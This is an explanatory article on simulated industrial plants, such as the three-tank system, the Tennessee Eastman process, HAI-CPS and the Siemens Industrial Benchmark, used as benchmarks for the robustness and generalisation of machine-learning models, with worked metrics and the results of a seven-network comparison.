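# Simulated plants as benchmarks for the robustness of machine learning in cyber-physical systems

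## Learned models, physical plants and the ways of testing them

A simulated plant is a computer model of a physical process, such as water flowing between tanks, that generates artificial sensor readings. Researchers use these readings to train and test machine-learning models intended for real systems such as waterworks, chemical plants and power grids. A simulation lets them reproduce a leak or a failed sensor repeatedly without damaging anything. However, it includes only the physics its developers wrote into its equations, so a model that scores well on it may not perform well in a real plant.

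A cyber-physical system is a physical process that sensors measure and computers steer. *Robustness and Generalization Performance of Deep Learning Models on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Windmann, Steude and Niggemann, 2023) gives autonomous vehicles, power grids and industrial control systems as examples. A simpler one is a water tank. Water flows in at the top and out through a valve at the bottom, and a sensor measures the level. A controller, which is a small computer, compares the reading with the level the operator has set. It opens the valve when the water is too high and closes it when the water is too low. Engineers call the physical process without its controller the plant. Errors spread easily around this control loop. If the sensor sticks at a high reading, the controller keeps the valve open and drains the tank, even though the water was never too high.

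A learned model is a program whose parameters are fitted to past data through training, instead of a set of rules that an engineer wrote by hand. Its most basic job in a plant is forecasting, which means predicting the next stretch of sensor readings from the most recent one.

A second task is anomaly detection, which means raising an alarm when the readings stop looking normal. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) describes the usual method. Engineers train a model on fault-free data until it reproduces normal readings accurately. They then compare the model's reproduction of new data with the actual readings, and count a gap above a preset threshold as an anomaly. A forecasting model can be used in the same way, by comparing its forecasts with the measurements. The method needs no examples of faults, which is an advantage because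 labelled data from real processes are scarce and, as *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* (2026) argues, will remain so.

Fault diagnosis goes further and identifies the cause. If the level reading in the tank suddenly drops, the tank may be leaking, which is a process fault (a fault in the plant itself), or the level sensor may be broken, which is a sensor fault. The level reading can look the same in both cases, so a diagnostic model has to use other measurements, such as the flow in the outlet pipe, to tell them apart.

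### Robustness and generalisation

Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance when its inputs are faulty, noisy or otherwise disturbed. The standard example is a failed level sensor that reads zero while the water behaves as usual. A robust forecaster still predicts the level roughly right from the other sensors and earlier readings. Windmann and colleagues built this test into a simulation of three connected tanks. They set one sensor to zero for up to 50 time steps, but kept the fault out of the last input steps and the period to be forecast so that they could score every forecast against an accurate record.

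Generalisation is how well a model performs on plant behaviour that its training data did not contain. In the same simulation, water mixes between tanks 1 and 2 during training, and later between tanks 2 and 3, but never between all three. In one of the tests, both connecting valves are open together for the first time. Every sensor works and the same equations govern the flow, so only the combination of open valves is new. Researchers call such data out-of-distribution because they come from conditions that differ from those of training.

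The two properties require opposite responses from a model, though they are easy to confuse because both involve readings unlike any it was trained on. A forecaster should ignore the zero from the dead sensor but treat the unfamiliar levels from the two open valves as real. A model that discounts everything unusual might do well on the first test and badly on the second.

*Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), technical report TR 24029-1 from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines robustness more widely, as the ability of an AI system "to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". A note adds that the report deals mainly with data input circumstances, such as a change of domain. That wording covers both the dead sensor and the open valves. The report is stricter about test goals and rejects "robust to inputs dissimilar to the training data",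 because a network could meet that goal fully or not at all depending on which inputs the tester picks. A usable test therefore has to specify its scenarios, such as tripled sensor noise or a sensor that reads zero for 50 steps.

### How the tests keep score

The common measure of forecast error is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. If a model forecasts water levels of 50, 52 and 54 centimetres and the actual levels are 50, 53 and 57, the gaps are 0, 1 and 3, their squares are 0, 1 and 9, and the MSE is 3.3. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones.

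To measure robustness, testers divide a model's error on disturbed test data by its clean error, which is its error on undisturbed test data. The result is called the degradation. If a sensor fails and a model's MSE rises from 1 to 3, its degradation is 3. A model whose MSE rises from 4 to 6 has a degradation of only 1.5, even though it forecasts less accurately both with and without the failure. In *Quantifying Robustness*, Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025) caution that their own relative measure likewise captures the effect of a disturbance but not how good the model was to begin with.

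Anomaly detectors need other measures. Take a test set of 1,000 samples, of which 100 are anomalous, and a detector that flags 120 samples, 80 of them rightly. Precision is the share of flagged samples that really are anomalous: 80/120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of anomalous samples that the detector flags: 80/100, or 0.80. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, also write it in terms of counts:

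F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of true alarms (80), FP the number of false alarms (40) and FN the number of missed anomalies (20), which gives 160/220, or 0.73.

Most detectors output an anomaly score rather than a yes or no, and the tester chooses the threshold above which a score counts as an anomaly. A low threshold catches more anomalies but also raises more false alarms. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every possible threshold, and the area under it summarizes the detector's performance in one number that does not depend on a particular threshold.

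Both F1 and this area depend on how many of the test samples are anomalous, which is a property of the test set and has nothing to do with the detector. The clearest way to see it is to label everything anomalous. Let p be the share of anomalous samples. Recall is then 1, because nothing escapes, and precision is p, because that is the share of the alarms that happen to be right. The harmonic mean of 1 and p is

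F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

*Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* (Flach and Kull, 2015) shows that no detector guessing at random can beat this score, so a useful detector has to exceed it. For the area under the precision-recall curve, the baseline is p. The scores of detectors with real skill also change with the ratio of positive to negative cases. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (Williams, 2020) works out how precision depends on this ratio when the detector's true and false alarm rates stay the same. The table applies that result to the detector above, which catches 80% of the anomalies and wrongly flags 4.4% of the normal samples.

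| Share of anomalous samples | F1 of the example detector | F1 of labelling everything anomalous | Precision-recall area of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 83% | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

In the last row, a working detector scores lower than labelling everything anomalous. According to Flach and Kull, this happens whenever a detector's precision or recall is below the share of anomalies in the data. The older ROC curve, which plots recall against the false alarm rate, does not have this problem, and random guessing gives an area of 0.5 under it whatever that share is. Flach and Kull also found that the area under the precision-recall curve can be higher for a model with a lower expected F1, so two studies may rank the same detectors differently only because they chose different measures.

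### Four sources of test data

All of these measures need data, and ISO/IEC allows the data to come from a real-world experiment, a simulation or a combination of the two.

A simulated plant, such as the three-tank system, computes its readings from equations. Other data are recorded from real plants in operation. *NoBOOM* (2025), a collection of datasets for anomaly detection, includes labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF. A tester can also corrupt recorded data on purpose, as Windmann and colleagues did by adding sensor drift, noise and irregular sampling at rising severity. A physical rig is a small apparatus that researchers build for experiments, such as the water-circulation testbed behind the SKAB dataset.

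These ways of testing overlap. The datasets that Windmann and colleagues corrupted include SKAB and SWaT, the latter a week of readings from a scaled-down water treatment plant. Tests on these datasets combine recordings from physical rigs with artificial faults.

### The Tennessee Eastman process

One simulated plant, now known as the Tennessee Eastman process, has dominated the field. Downs and Vogel (1993) published this model of an industrial chemical process in *A plant-wide industrial process control problem* so that others could develop and compare process control methods. Researchers later applied learned fault detectors to it.

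The plant has five main units. Gaseous reactants, which the model labels A, C, D and E, enter a reactor and form two liquid products:

A + C + D → G

A + C + E → H

Both reactions give off heat, and two side reactions make a byproduct. A condenser cools the vapour from the reactor, a separator splits the liquid from the gas, a compressor returns the gas to the reactor, and a stripper purifies the product. Because of this recycling, a change in one unit eventually affects the others. Downs and Vogel write that the process is "much more complex than it appears on first examination".

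Their model offers 41 measurements and 12 valves to manipulate. Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, break the measurements down into 22 continuous ones (pressures, temperatures, levels, flows) and 19 from composition analysers, which deliver a value only every 6 to 15 minutes and with a delay. The dataset they use records 11 manipulated variables, which makes 52 variables in all. It also has 20 built-in faults:

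| Faults | Form of the change | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Sudden step | Loss of feed A; a shift in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water |
| 8–12 | Random variation | Composition of a feed stream; temperature of feed C |
| 13 | Slow drift | Reaction kinetics |
| 14–15 | Sticking valve | Cooling-water valves of the reactor and the condenser |
| 16–20 | Undisclosed | None |

All 15 disclosed faults are in the process or its supplies, not in the sensors, so anyone who wants to use the benchmark to test robustness to sensor faults has to add them. Three of the faults (3, 9 and 15) disturb the plant so little that researchers widely regard them as undetectable and routinely leave them out of comparisons, which makes the average results look better.

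The timing of the faults also affects the scores. Each faulty run in this dataset lasts 48 hours, with a sample every three minutes, and the fault begins after eight hours, at sample 161 of 960. The remaining 800 samples, or 83% of the run, are anomalous, so labelling every sample anomalous gives an F1 score of 0.91 on a single faulty run (the last row of the F1 table). Adding fault-free runs lowers this baseline, so an F1 score on the Tennessee Eastman process means little unless the reader knows the mix of runs.

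The Tennessee Eastman process became the standard benchmark in large part because it was available. Downs and Vogel offered the simulation code, a set of FORTRAN subroutines, to anyone who asked, while chemical companies usually keep their data private. A simulation also records exactly when each fault begins, which plant logs seldom do. According to *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025), the field had no other sizeable dataset for chemical processes until then. Hartung, Franks and colleagues (2023) wrote that it had been a standard litmus test for nearly three decades, and *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) still treats it as the de facto benchmark. Researchers have also enlarged it. In *An extended Tennessee Eastman simulation dataset for fault-detection and decision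 support systems*, Reinartz, Kulahci and Ravn (2021) simulated 28 faults at several magnitudes in six operating modes, and the transitions between modes.

Researchers now disagree about whether simulated plants should serve as benchmarks. In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) argue that simulators miss the noise and irregular faults of real plants, and they report far lower scores on pilot-plant recordings than the literature commonly reports for the Tennessee Eastman process. Windmann and colleagues favour simulation because it gives the experimenter complete control over the system's behaviour. They argue that a recorded dataset is fixed, and that real plants are so intricate that an experimenter cannot reliably predict the effect of an intervention.

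## The case for simulated plants

No model can forecast an arbitrary time series, which makes generalisation hard to test fairly. The test data must be unfamiliar but still share something with the training data that the model could have learned. Windmann and colleagues argue that a simulated plant meets this condition because the same physical equations produce both sets of data. An experimenter can change the order of operations or open the valves further and run the equations again. The readings will be new to the model, but it can still predict them if it has learned how the water flows.

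Hein, Hentschel and colleagues at Siemens had earlier given more practical reasons in *Introduction to the "Industrial Benchmark"* (2016). They wrote that a test on a simulation is usually faster, cheaper and safer than one on a real system, and can supply enough data for statistically significant results. The experimenter can also observe, save, restore and set the plant's internal state. For example, an engineer can save the state just before a leak, run the simulation without the leak, then restore the state and run it again with the leak. If the random noise is the same in both runs, the leak causes every difference between them. A real plant does not allow this comparison, because the feed or the weather might change between runs.

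A simulation also holds the true values of quantities that no sensor measures. Steude, Windmann and Niggemann (2021) used these values in *Learning Physical Concepts in CPS* to check what a neural network had learned. They simulated 10,000 short runs of a three-tank system, varying two inflows and two valve coefficients, and trained the network to compress the level readings of each run into five numbers. Then they compared these numbers with the true inflows and coefficients. Three of the numbers clearly tracked a true quantity, although the network did not separate the four quantities cleanly. Another carried almost no information, which makes sense because only four quantities varied.

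In a second experiment, Steude and colleagues trained networks to answer questions such as how long tank 1 takes to fill when all the valves are closed. They computed the correct answers in advance. On a real system they would have had to run an experiment for each answer, which they say is rarely feasible.

### The three-tank equations

The simulated plant that Windmann and colleagues propose as a benchmark consists of three water tanks in a row. Pumps feed tanks 1 and 3, one valve connects tanks 1 and 2, another connects tanks 2 and 3, and a third drains tank 3. Three equations describe how the water levels h₁, h₂ and h₃ change:

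dh₁/dt = q₁ − k₁₂ · sign(h₁ − h₂) · √|h₁ − h₂|

dh₂/dt = k₁₂ · sign(h₁ − h₂) · √|h₁ − h₂| − k₂₃ · sign(h₂ − h₃) · √|h₂ − h₃|

dh₃/dt = q₃ + k₂₃ · sign(h₂ − h₃) · √|h₂ − h₃| − k₃ · √h₃

The left side of each equation is the speed at which a level rises or falls. The terms q₁ and q₃ are the inflows from the pumps.

The terms with k₁₂ and k₂₃ describe the flow between neighbouring tanks. The coefficient k depends on how far the valve is open and is zero when the valve is closed. The sign function is +1 if the first tank is fuller and −1 if the second is, so water always runs from the higher level to the lower. The square root follows from Bernoulli's law, which relates the speed of a flow to the pressure behind it. Quadrupling the difference in level therefore only doubles the flow. Each of these terms appears once with a minus and once with a plus, because the water that leaves one tank enters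 the next.

The last term, k₃ · √h₃, is the outflow from tank 3. It has no sign function because water can't flow back in through the drain.

Suppose the levels are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.25, all three valve coefficients are 0.1, and both pumps are off. The flows are then:

- from tank 1 to tank 2: 0.1 × √0.4 ≈ 0.063
- from tank 2 to tank 3: 0.1 × √0.25 = 0.05
- out of tank 3: 0.1 × √0.25 = 0.05

Tank 1 therefore falls at a rate of about 0.063. Tank 2 gains 0.063 and loses 0.05, so it rises at about 0.013. Tank 3 gains as much as it loses, so its level stays the same. One time step later, the levels are roughly 0.837, 0.513 and 0.25. The computer calculates new flows from these levels and repeats the process for as many steps as the experimenter wants.

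### The cycle and the seven scenarios

Windmann and colleagues run this plant through a fixed production cycle of seven process phases:

1. Fill tank 1.
2. Mix tanks 1 and 2.
3. Mix tanks 2 and 3.
4. Refill tank 1.
5. Mix tanks 1 and 2 again.
6. Mix tanks 2 and 3 again.
7. Empty tank 3.

Each phase lasts 50 time steps, so a full cycle takes 350. The pump and valve settings stay constant within a phase and change abruptly when it ends.

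Two additions make the data more like a real plant's. The inflow follows a slow cosine trend, which imitates a plant that ramps up production and later shuts it down. The simulation also adds Gaussian noise (random errors that follow a bell curve) to the sensor readings. This noise does not affect the water itself.

A model receives 250 time steps of readings, the length of five phases, and has to forecast the three levels over the next 50. The window starts at a random point, so the forecast almost always runs across a change of phase, and the model has to anticipate the change from the pattern so far. Windmann and colleagues draw 1,000 such samples for training and 100 each for validation and testing. They call this simulation the standard scenario and change it in seven ways:

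| Scenario | Change to the standard simulation | Tested as |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sensor faults | One false reading from one sensor in half of the samples; one sensor at zero for up to 50 steps in the other half | Robustness |
| 2. Increased noise | Three times the Gaussian noise on all sensors | Robustness |
| 3. Variable phase duration | Phases randomly longer or shorter than 50 steps | Robustness |
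| 4. Scaled inflow and outflow | Inflows and valve coefficients 50% higher | Generalisation |
| 5. Independent phases merged | Tank 1 fills while tank 3 empties, which leaves six phases | Generalisation |
| 6. Independent phases merged, with a stable phase | As in Scenario 5, plus a phase in which the levels stay constant | Generalisation |
| 7. Dependent phases merged | Both connecting valves open at once, so all three tanks mix | Generalisation |

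Scenario 3 fits its label poorly. The sensors work normally and only the plant's timing changes, so the scenario could equally count as a test of generalisation.

Full control over the plant helps an experimenter separate the effects of different changes, as Scenarios 5 and 6 show. Scenario 5 merges two phases, which creates a new combination but also shortens the cycle from seven phases to six. If a model fails, either change could be the cause. Scenario 6 therefore adds a phase in which nothing happens, which restores the original length. A model that does much better in Scenario 6 than in Scenario 5 has probably relied on the timing of the cycle. The separation is imperfect because the training data didn't include a phase with constant levels either. With recorded data, however, an experimenter could make this comparison only if the plant happened to have run in both ways.

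The equations also explain why Windmann and colleagues call the merged phases in Scenario 5 independent and those in Scenario 7 dependent. In Scenario 5, filling tank 1 changes only h₁ and emptying tank 3 changes only h₃, so each tank behaves as it did in training. In Scenario 7, both flows act on tank 2. With the levels from the worked example, tank 2 would rise at 0.063 if only the first valve were open and fall at 0.05 if only the second were. With both open, it rises at 0.013, the sum of the two rates. A model that has learned the two flows separately has enough information to compute this sum, but it must recompute the flows as the levels change, because adding two complete forecasts from training would give the wrong answer.

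Scenario 4 changes less than it appears to. Windmann and colleagues do not derive its effect, but it follows from their equations. Let F(h) stand for the right-hand sides. Every term in them contains exactly one inflow or one valve coefficient, so multiplying all of these by 1.5 multiplies the whole by 1.5:

dh/dt = 1.5 · F(h)

If h(t) is a solution of the original equations, then h(1.5t) is a solution of the new ones, because its rate of change is 1.5 times the original rate at the same levels. Starting from the same levels, the water passes through the same sequence of levels, but 1.5 times as fast. In the worked example, the rates become about −0.095, +0.020 and 0.

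The phases still last 50 steps, but each now changes the water level as much as 75 steps would in the standard simulation. A filling phase adds 50% more water, which helps to explain why Windmann and colleagues report generally higher levels in this scenario. The levels at which inflow and outflow would balance stay the same because both have grown by the same factor. Scenario 4 thus tests whether a model can handle familiar movements that happen faster, in phases of the same length and at levels that may exceed those in training.

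### Why tanks

Steude and colleagues chose three tanks because the system is simple enough for people to understand what a model should learn from it, and because researchers can extend it step by step until it is as complex as the Tennessee Eastman process. Windmann and colleagues likewise suggest a four-tank version as a next step.

Tanks also have a long history in control engineering. Heiming and Lunze (1999), in *Definition of the three-tank benchmark problem for controller reconfiguration*, proposed a set of coupled tanks as a test for controllers that have to find a new strategy after a fault. Farias, Queiroz and colleagues (2018), in *Sim3Tanks*, explain that the plant normally uses only the left and middle tanks and has to keep a steady flow out of the middle one. The right tank is a spare that a reconfigured controller can bring into use.

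Farias and colleagues report that researchers have since used the benchmark widely, and they compare it to wastewater treatment, stirred-tank reactors and refineries. It can also serve several branches of control theory. In *Experiments with the Three-Tank Systems*, Lunze, Steffen and Supavatanakul note that an engineer can treat it as a nonlinear system with several inputs and outputs, a system that moves in discrete time steps or events, or a hybrid of continuous and discrete behaviour. The hybrid view suits the machine-learning benchmark best because the water moves continuously while the valves switch abruptly.

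Another well-known tank benchmark has adjustable difficulty. *Teaching Multivariable Control Using the Quadruple-Tank Process* (Johansson, Horch and colleagues, 1999) describes an apparatus of four tanks and two pumps that the Lund Institute of Technology built in 1996. Two upper tanks drain into two lower ones, and the controller has to regulate the levels in the lower pair. For each pump, a valve sets how much water goes directly to the lower tank on the same side and how much goes to the upper tank on the opposite side.

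When most of the water goes directly to the lower tanks, each pump mainly affects its own side and the levels are easy to control. When most of it goes to the upper tanks, each pump mainly affects the opposite side, and only after a delay, so the levels settle almost ten times more slowly. Some students thought their controller was broken and stopped the experiment to look for the mistake.

The quadruple-tank process is a physical rig whose equations, like those of the simulated tanks, come from Bernoulli's law and conservation of mass. Students in Stockholm measured its parameters and then used the rig to test controllers they had designed on a computer. This supports the case for simulated tanks because it shows that equations of this kind describe real apparatus well enough to design controllers, though not that a simulation of three tanks can represent a refinery.

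### Faults on demand

Many benchmarks use simulated data because examples of real faults are scarce, as Pill, Jung and colleagues note in *The DX Competition 2025 and Its Benchmarks*. Some faults are also too dangerous to cause on purpose. One of the three test systems in their competition is LUMEN, a rocket engine of the German Aerospace Center that burns methane with liquid oxygen. Causing faults in it to collect data might make the engine fail catastrophically, so competitors receive a simulator instead. The simulator reproduces measurements from the real engine with errors below 10%, but Pill and colleagues concede that it remains an approximation and that closing the gap to the real engine is not trivial.

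Simulated tanks let researchers choose faults much more systematically. Farias and colleagues built 21 faults into Sim3Tanks, their simulator of the Heiming and Lunze plant. Two affect the actuators that regulate the inflow, seven are leaks or clogs in the plant, and twelve affect the sensors. The user sets the severity of each fault on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a value of 0.2 for an actuator fault closes the valve by 20%. A fault can begin suddenly, or it can grow steadily, stay at its peak and then recede.

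Labels are especially valuable when a controller hides the fault. In the slow leak that Farias and colleagues describe, the level drops slightly, the controller adds more water, and the level returns to normal. An operator who watches only the level may notice nothing until the inflow reaches its maximum and can no longer compensate. Someone labelling the records of a real plant could easily date the leak hours too late, and a detector that found it early would then be penalised. A simulation avoids this problem because it records exactly when the leak began.

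### Benchmarks that vary the plant

Testing a method on a single three-tank system reveals little about how it copes with larger plants. Balzereit, Diedrich and colleagues (2021) objected that developers of methods for detecting, diagnosing and repairing faults mostly showed that their method worked on a single use case. Their paper, *An Ensemble of Benchmarks for the Evaluation of AI Methods*, therefore presents seven simulated tank systems of different sizes and complexities.

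In *An AI benchmark for diagnosis, reconfiguration & planning*, Ehrhardt, Ramonat and colleagues (2022) assembled 16 simulated plants from modules and tested them with single faults and with several faults at once. They criticised existing benchmarks for neglecting running time and how it grows with the size of the problem. This growth matters in diagnosis because the number of possible explanations rises quickly as components are added. If each component can be either healthy or broken, 10 components have 1,024 possible combinations and 20 have more than a million. A program that checks them one by one may work well on a plant with three tanks but be too slow for a factory.

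HAI-CPS, the successor to this benchmark, contains ten plant configurations of increasing complexity (Ehrhardt, Moddemann and Niggemann, 2025, *Welcome to the Documentation of HAI-CPS*). According to its *Benchmark* page, users can compare their methods by the complexity of the plant and by the complexity of the anomalies. A researcher can hold one constant and raise the other to find out whether a method fails because the plant is more complex or because several faults overlap.

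The plants combine four types of module, which HAI-CPS's *CPS Modules* page describes:

- A mixer blends liquid from three tanks in a fourth.
- A filter module pumps liquid through a filter that gradually clogs.
- A distillation module heats the liquid, separates its components and collects them in two tanks.
- A bottling module opens and closes its outlet at fixed intervals.

Each module has its own controller, which moves it from one step to the next. The simulation also varies the pump speeds at random. This noise changes the flow of liquid through the whole plant, whereas the noise in the three-tank benchmark changes only the sensor readings. A model tested on HAI-CPS therefore has to track fluctuations in the process itself as well as interpret its readings.

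The code repository, HAI-CPPS (the benchmark goes by both names), lists eight types of anomaly:

| Part affected | Anomalies |
|---|---|
| Flow path | A leak; a partial clog |
| Pump | Performance reduced to 75%; performance reduced to 50%; irregular speed |
| Valves | An inlet valve that stays 20% open; an outlet valve that stays 20% open |
| Filter | 50% pollution from the start |

Some of these disturb only the module where they occur, while others spread to the rest of the plant. Like the Tennessee Eastman process, HAI-CPS lacks sensor faults.

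According to HAI-CPS's *Anomalies and Diagnosis* page, every anomaly corresponds to one specific fault, so its label also identifies the cause. In a real plant, engineers would have to infer the cause from the symptoms. However, the simulation produces a leak by opening a hidden valve and records that valve's position as a channel. A model that receives this channel can identify the leak without learning anything about leaks. According to the documentation, users should therefore remove it, along with similar channels for other faults.

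A model with access to the clock could also learn to raise the alarm at a fixed time, because the designers inject each single anomaly after 2,500 seconds in the example setup. Users can avoid this by changing the onset in a configuration file and simulating the plant again.

### Copying the difficulty instead of the plant

All these benchmarks imitate a recognisable plant. Some researchers think a simulator should reproduce what makes industrial data difficult, whether or not it resembles an actual plant.

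Zimmering, Niggemann and colleagues (2021) proposed one version of this idea in *Generating Artificial Sensor Data for the Comparison of Unsupervised Machine Learning Methods*. They observed that developers had no agreed datasets and so defined their own benchmarks, and that many claimed their algorithms beat the others without a fair comparison. They did not think detailed physical models were a good remedy, because such models take great effort to build, apply to one domain and are often confidential.

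The generator built by Zimmering and colleagues starts with three hidden variables that change over time according to simple linear equations. It moves through 5 or 15 operating modes, much as a production line moves through its steps. A function then turns the three variables into 10 or 50 artificial sensor signals, because in industrial data many sensors typically respond to a few underlying processes. By varying the settings and the faults, Zimmering and colleagues produced 1,728 datasets of graded difficulty. They left out sensor faults and did not claim that their data would replace real data.

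The best-known simulator of this kind is the Industrial Benchmark from Siemens. Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017), in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*, state that they did not design it to approximate any real system, "but to pose the same hardness and complexity". They drew on their experience with gas and wind turbines. The benchmark is meant for reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns to control something by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. Hein, Hentschel and colleagues had noted that it could also be used to test how well programs forecast and detect changes.

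The agent can adjust three settings, called velocity, gain and shift, each between 0 and 100. It also sees a setpoint, which it cannot change. Hein, Depeweg and colleagues compare the setpoint to the load that customers demand from a power plant. The reward depends on two costs, consumption and fatigue, and fatigue counts three times as much:

reward = −consumption − 3 · fatigue

The costs pull in opposite directions. The following values come from the benchmark's equations for operational cost, which is the main part of consumption, and for basic fatigue, before random effects. The setpoint and gain are both 50:

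| Velocity | Operational cost | Basic fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 275 |
| 50 | 70 | 61 |
| 100 | 518 | 25 |

An agent that looks at only one cost will therefore choose an extreme setting and do badly overall.

Hein, Depeweg and colleagues added further difficulties they knew from industry. The operational cost of an action is spread over the readings five to nine steps later, so the agent cannot easily tell which action caused it. The agent sees only six of the 20 numbers needed to fully describe the plant's state. The noise grows with the reading, from a standard deviation of 3 at a consumption of 100 to 11 at a consumption of 500. A hidden variable can also pass a threshold beyond which it amplifies itself, which drives fatigue up sharply.

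The setpoint makes the benchmark useful for testing generalisation. Each value from 0 to 100 defines a slightly different plant, and two plants differ more the further apart their setpoints are. A researcher can train a model mostly on data from setpoint 50, then test it at 75 and 100 to measure how its performance falls with distance from 50. The three-tank scenarios have no such scale, so nobody can say whether opening two valves at once is a larger change than speeding up the flows by half.

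Researchers still use the Industrial Benchmark. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) trained 50 agents on it from scratch with each of three algorithms. With two of the algorithms, the agents either solved the task or failed badly, depending on their random starting values, which a single run would not have shown. The 150 runs took more than five million steps on the simulated plant, and no factory would have allowed an untrained agent that many on a real one.

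Gu and colleagues nevertheless called the benchmark's reward flawed because it "simply encourages inaction". They replaced it with one that mainly rewards the agent for bringing the velocity to a target of 70 and treats consumption and fatigue as minor penalties. Their criticism seems to rest partly on a different reading of the task. Hein, Depeweg and colleagues defined the setpoint as an external condition and set no target for velocity, and their equations heavily penalize a very low velocity because it causes fatigue. If the benchmark modeled a particular turbine, the two groups could have asked its operators what a good controller should achieve. The Industrial Benchmark represents no particular plant, so its users have to settle that question among themselves.

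Hein, Hentschel and colleagues had noted a related dilemma when they introduced the benchmark. A simulator that differs from the real system may be too easy or pose artificial difficulties, which can push the development of algorithms in the wrong direction. This is a reason to copy one plant as closely as possible. But an algorithm tuned to one plant may do poorly on the next, and most researchers want methods that work on many. Hein and colleagues left the dilemma unresolved and recommended testing on a wide variety of simulations.

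## What the three-tank study found

In 2023, Windmann and colleagues tested seven neural networks on the three-tank benchmark. They trained all seven from scratch on the standard scenario. The networks belong to four families:

- The multilayer perceptron (MLP) takes in the whole window at once and passes it through up to three layers of weighted sums.
- The gated recurrent unit (GRU) reads the window step by step and updates an internal memory. One version forecasts all 50 steps from the final memory. The other, GRU-AR, forecasts one step, treats the result as a new reading, and repeats this until it has all 50.
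- The temporal convolutional network (TCN) slides small filters along the series to pick out patterns. Its variant TCN-FAE first squeezes the window into a short code, from which it has to reconstruct the input as well as produce the forecast.
- The Transformer weighs every time step against every other. In its variant Transformer-CE, filters first combine each step with the steps just before it.

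Windmann and colleagues trained each network for at most 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), stopping early if the validation error had not fallen for 50 epochs. They chose each network's size and settings by trying many combinations.

The seven networks were almost equally accurate on undisturbed test data. Their mean squared errors ranged from 0.28 for GRU-AR to 0.38 for the TCN and the Transformer, so accuracy on this data alone gave little reason to prefer one network to another.

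### Sensor faults, noise and irregular timing

The disturbed scenarios separated them. The table gives the error in each scenario and the degradation under sensor faults.

| Model | Clean error | Sensor faults | Degradation under sensor faults | Tripled noise | Variable phase duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.32 | 0.98 | 3.1 | 2.34 | 0.72 |
| GRU | 0.33 | 2.97 | 9.0 | 2.48 | 0.92 |
| GRU-AR | 0.28 | 2.05 | 7.3 | 2.42 | 0.89 |
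| TCN | 0.38 | 5.65 | 14.9 | 2.77 | 1.21 |
| TCN-FAE | 0.34 | 4.02 | 11.8 | 2.40 | 1.11 |
| Transformer | 0.38 | 15.55 | 40.9 | 3.78 | 1.28 |
| Transformer-CE | 0.37 | 8.78 | 23.7 | 3.40 | 1.04 |

With faulty sensors, the MLP's error tripled and the Transformer's rose 41-fold. In one example that Windmann and colleagues plotted, the Transformer got all three water levels wrong. Its forecast for tank 2 started at a high level although the tank had just emptied. Such a jump never occurs in the training data, and the tank equations rule it out. The MLP's forecast for the same sample hardly changed. Across the seven networks, the number of parameters had no clear relation to robustness.

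Tripling the standard deviation of Gaussian noise multiplies its variance by nine. If the readings to be forecast also contain the noise, no forecaster can push its mean squared error below that variance, because nobody can predict random errors. A variance of 0.25 in the standard scenario would become 2.25 in the noisy one, which would account for most of the MLP's errors of 0.32 and 2.34. The study does not give this breakdown, but Windmann and colleagues do note that such randomness cannot be predicted perfectly. If the estimate is right, noise makes up most of every network's clean error, which would explain why such different designs scored so alike. It would also mean that most of the rise under tripled noise was unavoidable for five of the seven networks. The two Transformers, at 3.40 and 3.78, lost a good deal of accuracy beyond that.

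Variable phase durations did the least damage. Part of that increase was unavoidable too, since the length of each phase was random.

### New behaviour, before and after fine-tuning

For the four generalisation scenarios, Windmann and colleagues tested each network before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning meant training the network further on data from the new scenario, for up to 50 epochs. Each cell shows both errors, with the one before fine-tuning first.

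| Scenario | MLP | GRU | GRU-AR | TCN | TCN-FAE | Transformer | Transformer-CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Flows 50% higher | 0.53 → 0.53 | 10.27 → 0.53 | 14.80 → 0.53 | 1.52 → 1.32 | 1.28 → 1.49 | 13.06 → 2.59 | 19.04 → 1.66 |
| 5. Independent phases merged | 6.01 → 0.44 | 4.79 → 0.35 | 2.56 → 0.35 | 5.18 → 0.57 | 6.47 → 2.93 | 4.13 → 0.47 | 4.97 → 0.44 |
| 6. As 5, plus an idle phase | 1.27 → 0.43 | 1.28 → 0.39 | 1.32 → 0.35 | 2.52 → 0.50 | 1.71 → 1.40 | 1.51 → 0.46 | 1.57 → 0.40 |
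| 7. Dependent phases merged | 6.02 → 0.35 | 9.65 → 0.37 | 8.12 → 0.36 | 8.28 → 1.02 | 7.21 → 2.19 | 9.45 → 0.99 | 8.06 → 0.79 |

The MLP and both TCNs forecast the faster flows of Scenario 4 fairly well without any new training, while the errors of the GRUs and the Transformers rose to between 10 and 19. One possible reason, which the study did not test, is how the networks handle large numbers. A GRU keeps the values in its memory between −1 and 1, and a standard Transformer repeatedly rescales its internal signals. Either step could distort water levels above those in the training data, whereas the MLP's layers do not limit values in this way.

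No network predicted the merged phases well at first. In Scenario 5, GRU-AR had the lowest error, and the MLP, the most robust network under sensor faults, had the second-highest. In Scenario 7, every network's error was at least 6.

Fine-tuning removed most of these errors. The MLP and the two GRUs finished with errors between 0.35 and 0.44 in Scenarios 5 to 7, close to their clean errors on the standard scenario. The merged phases are therefore no harder to forecast than the old ones once a network has trained on them.

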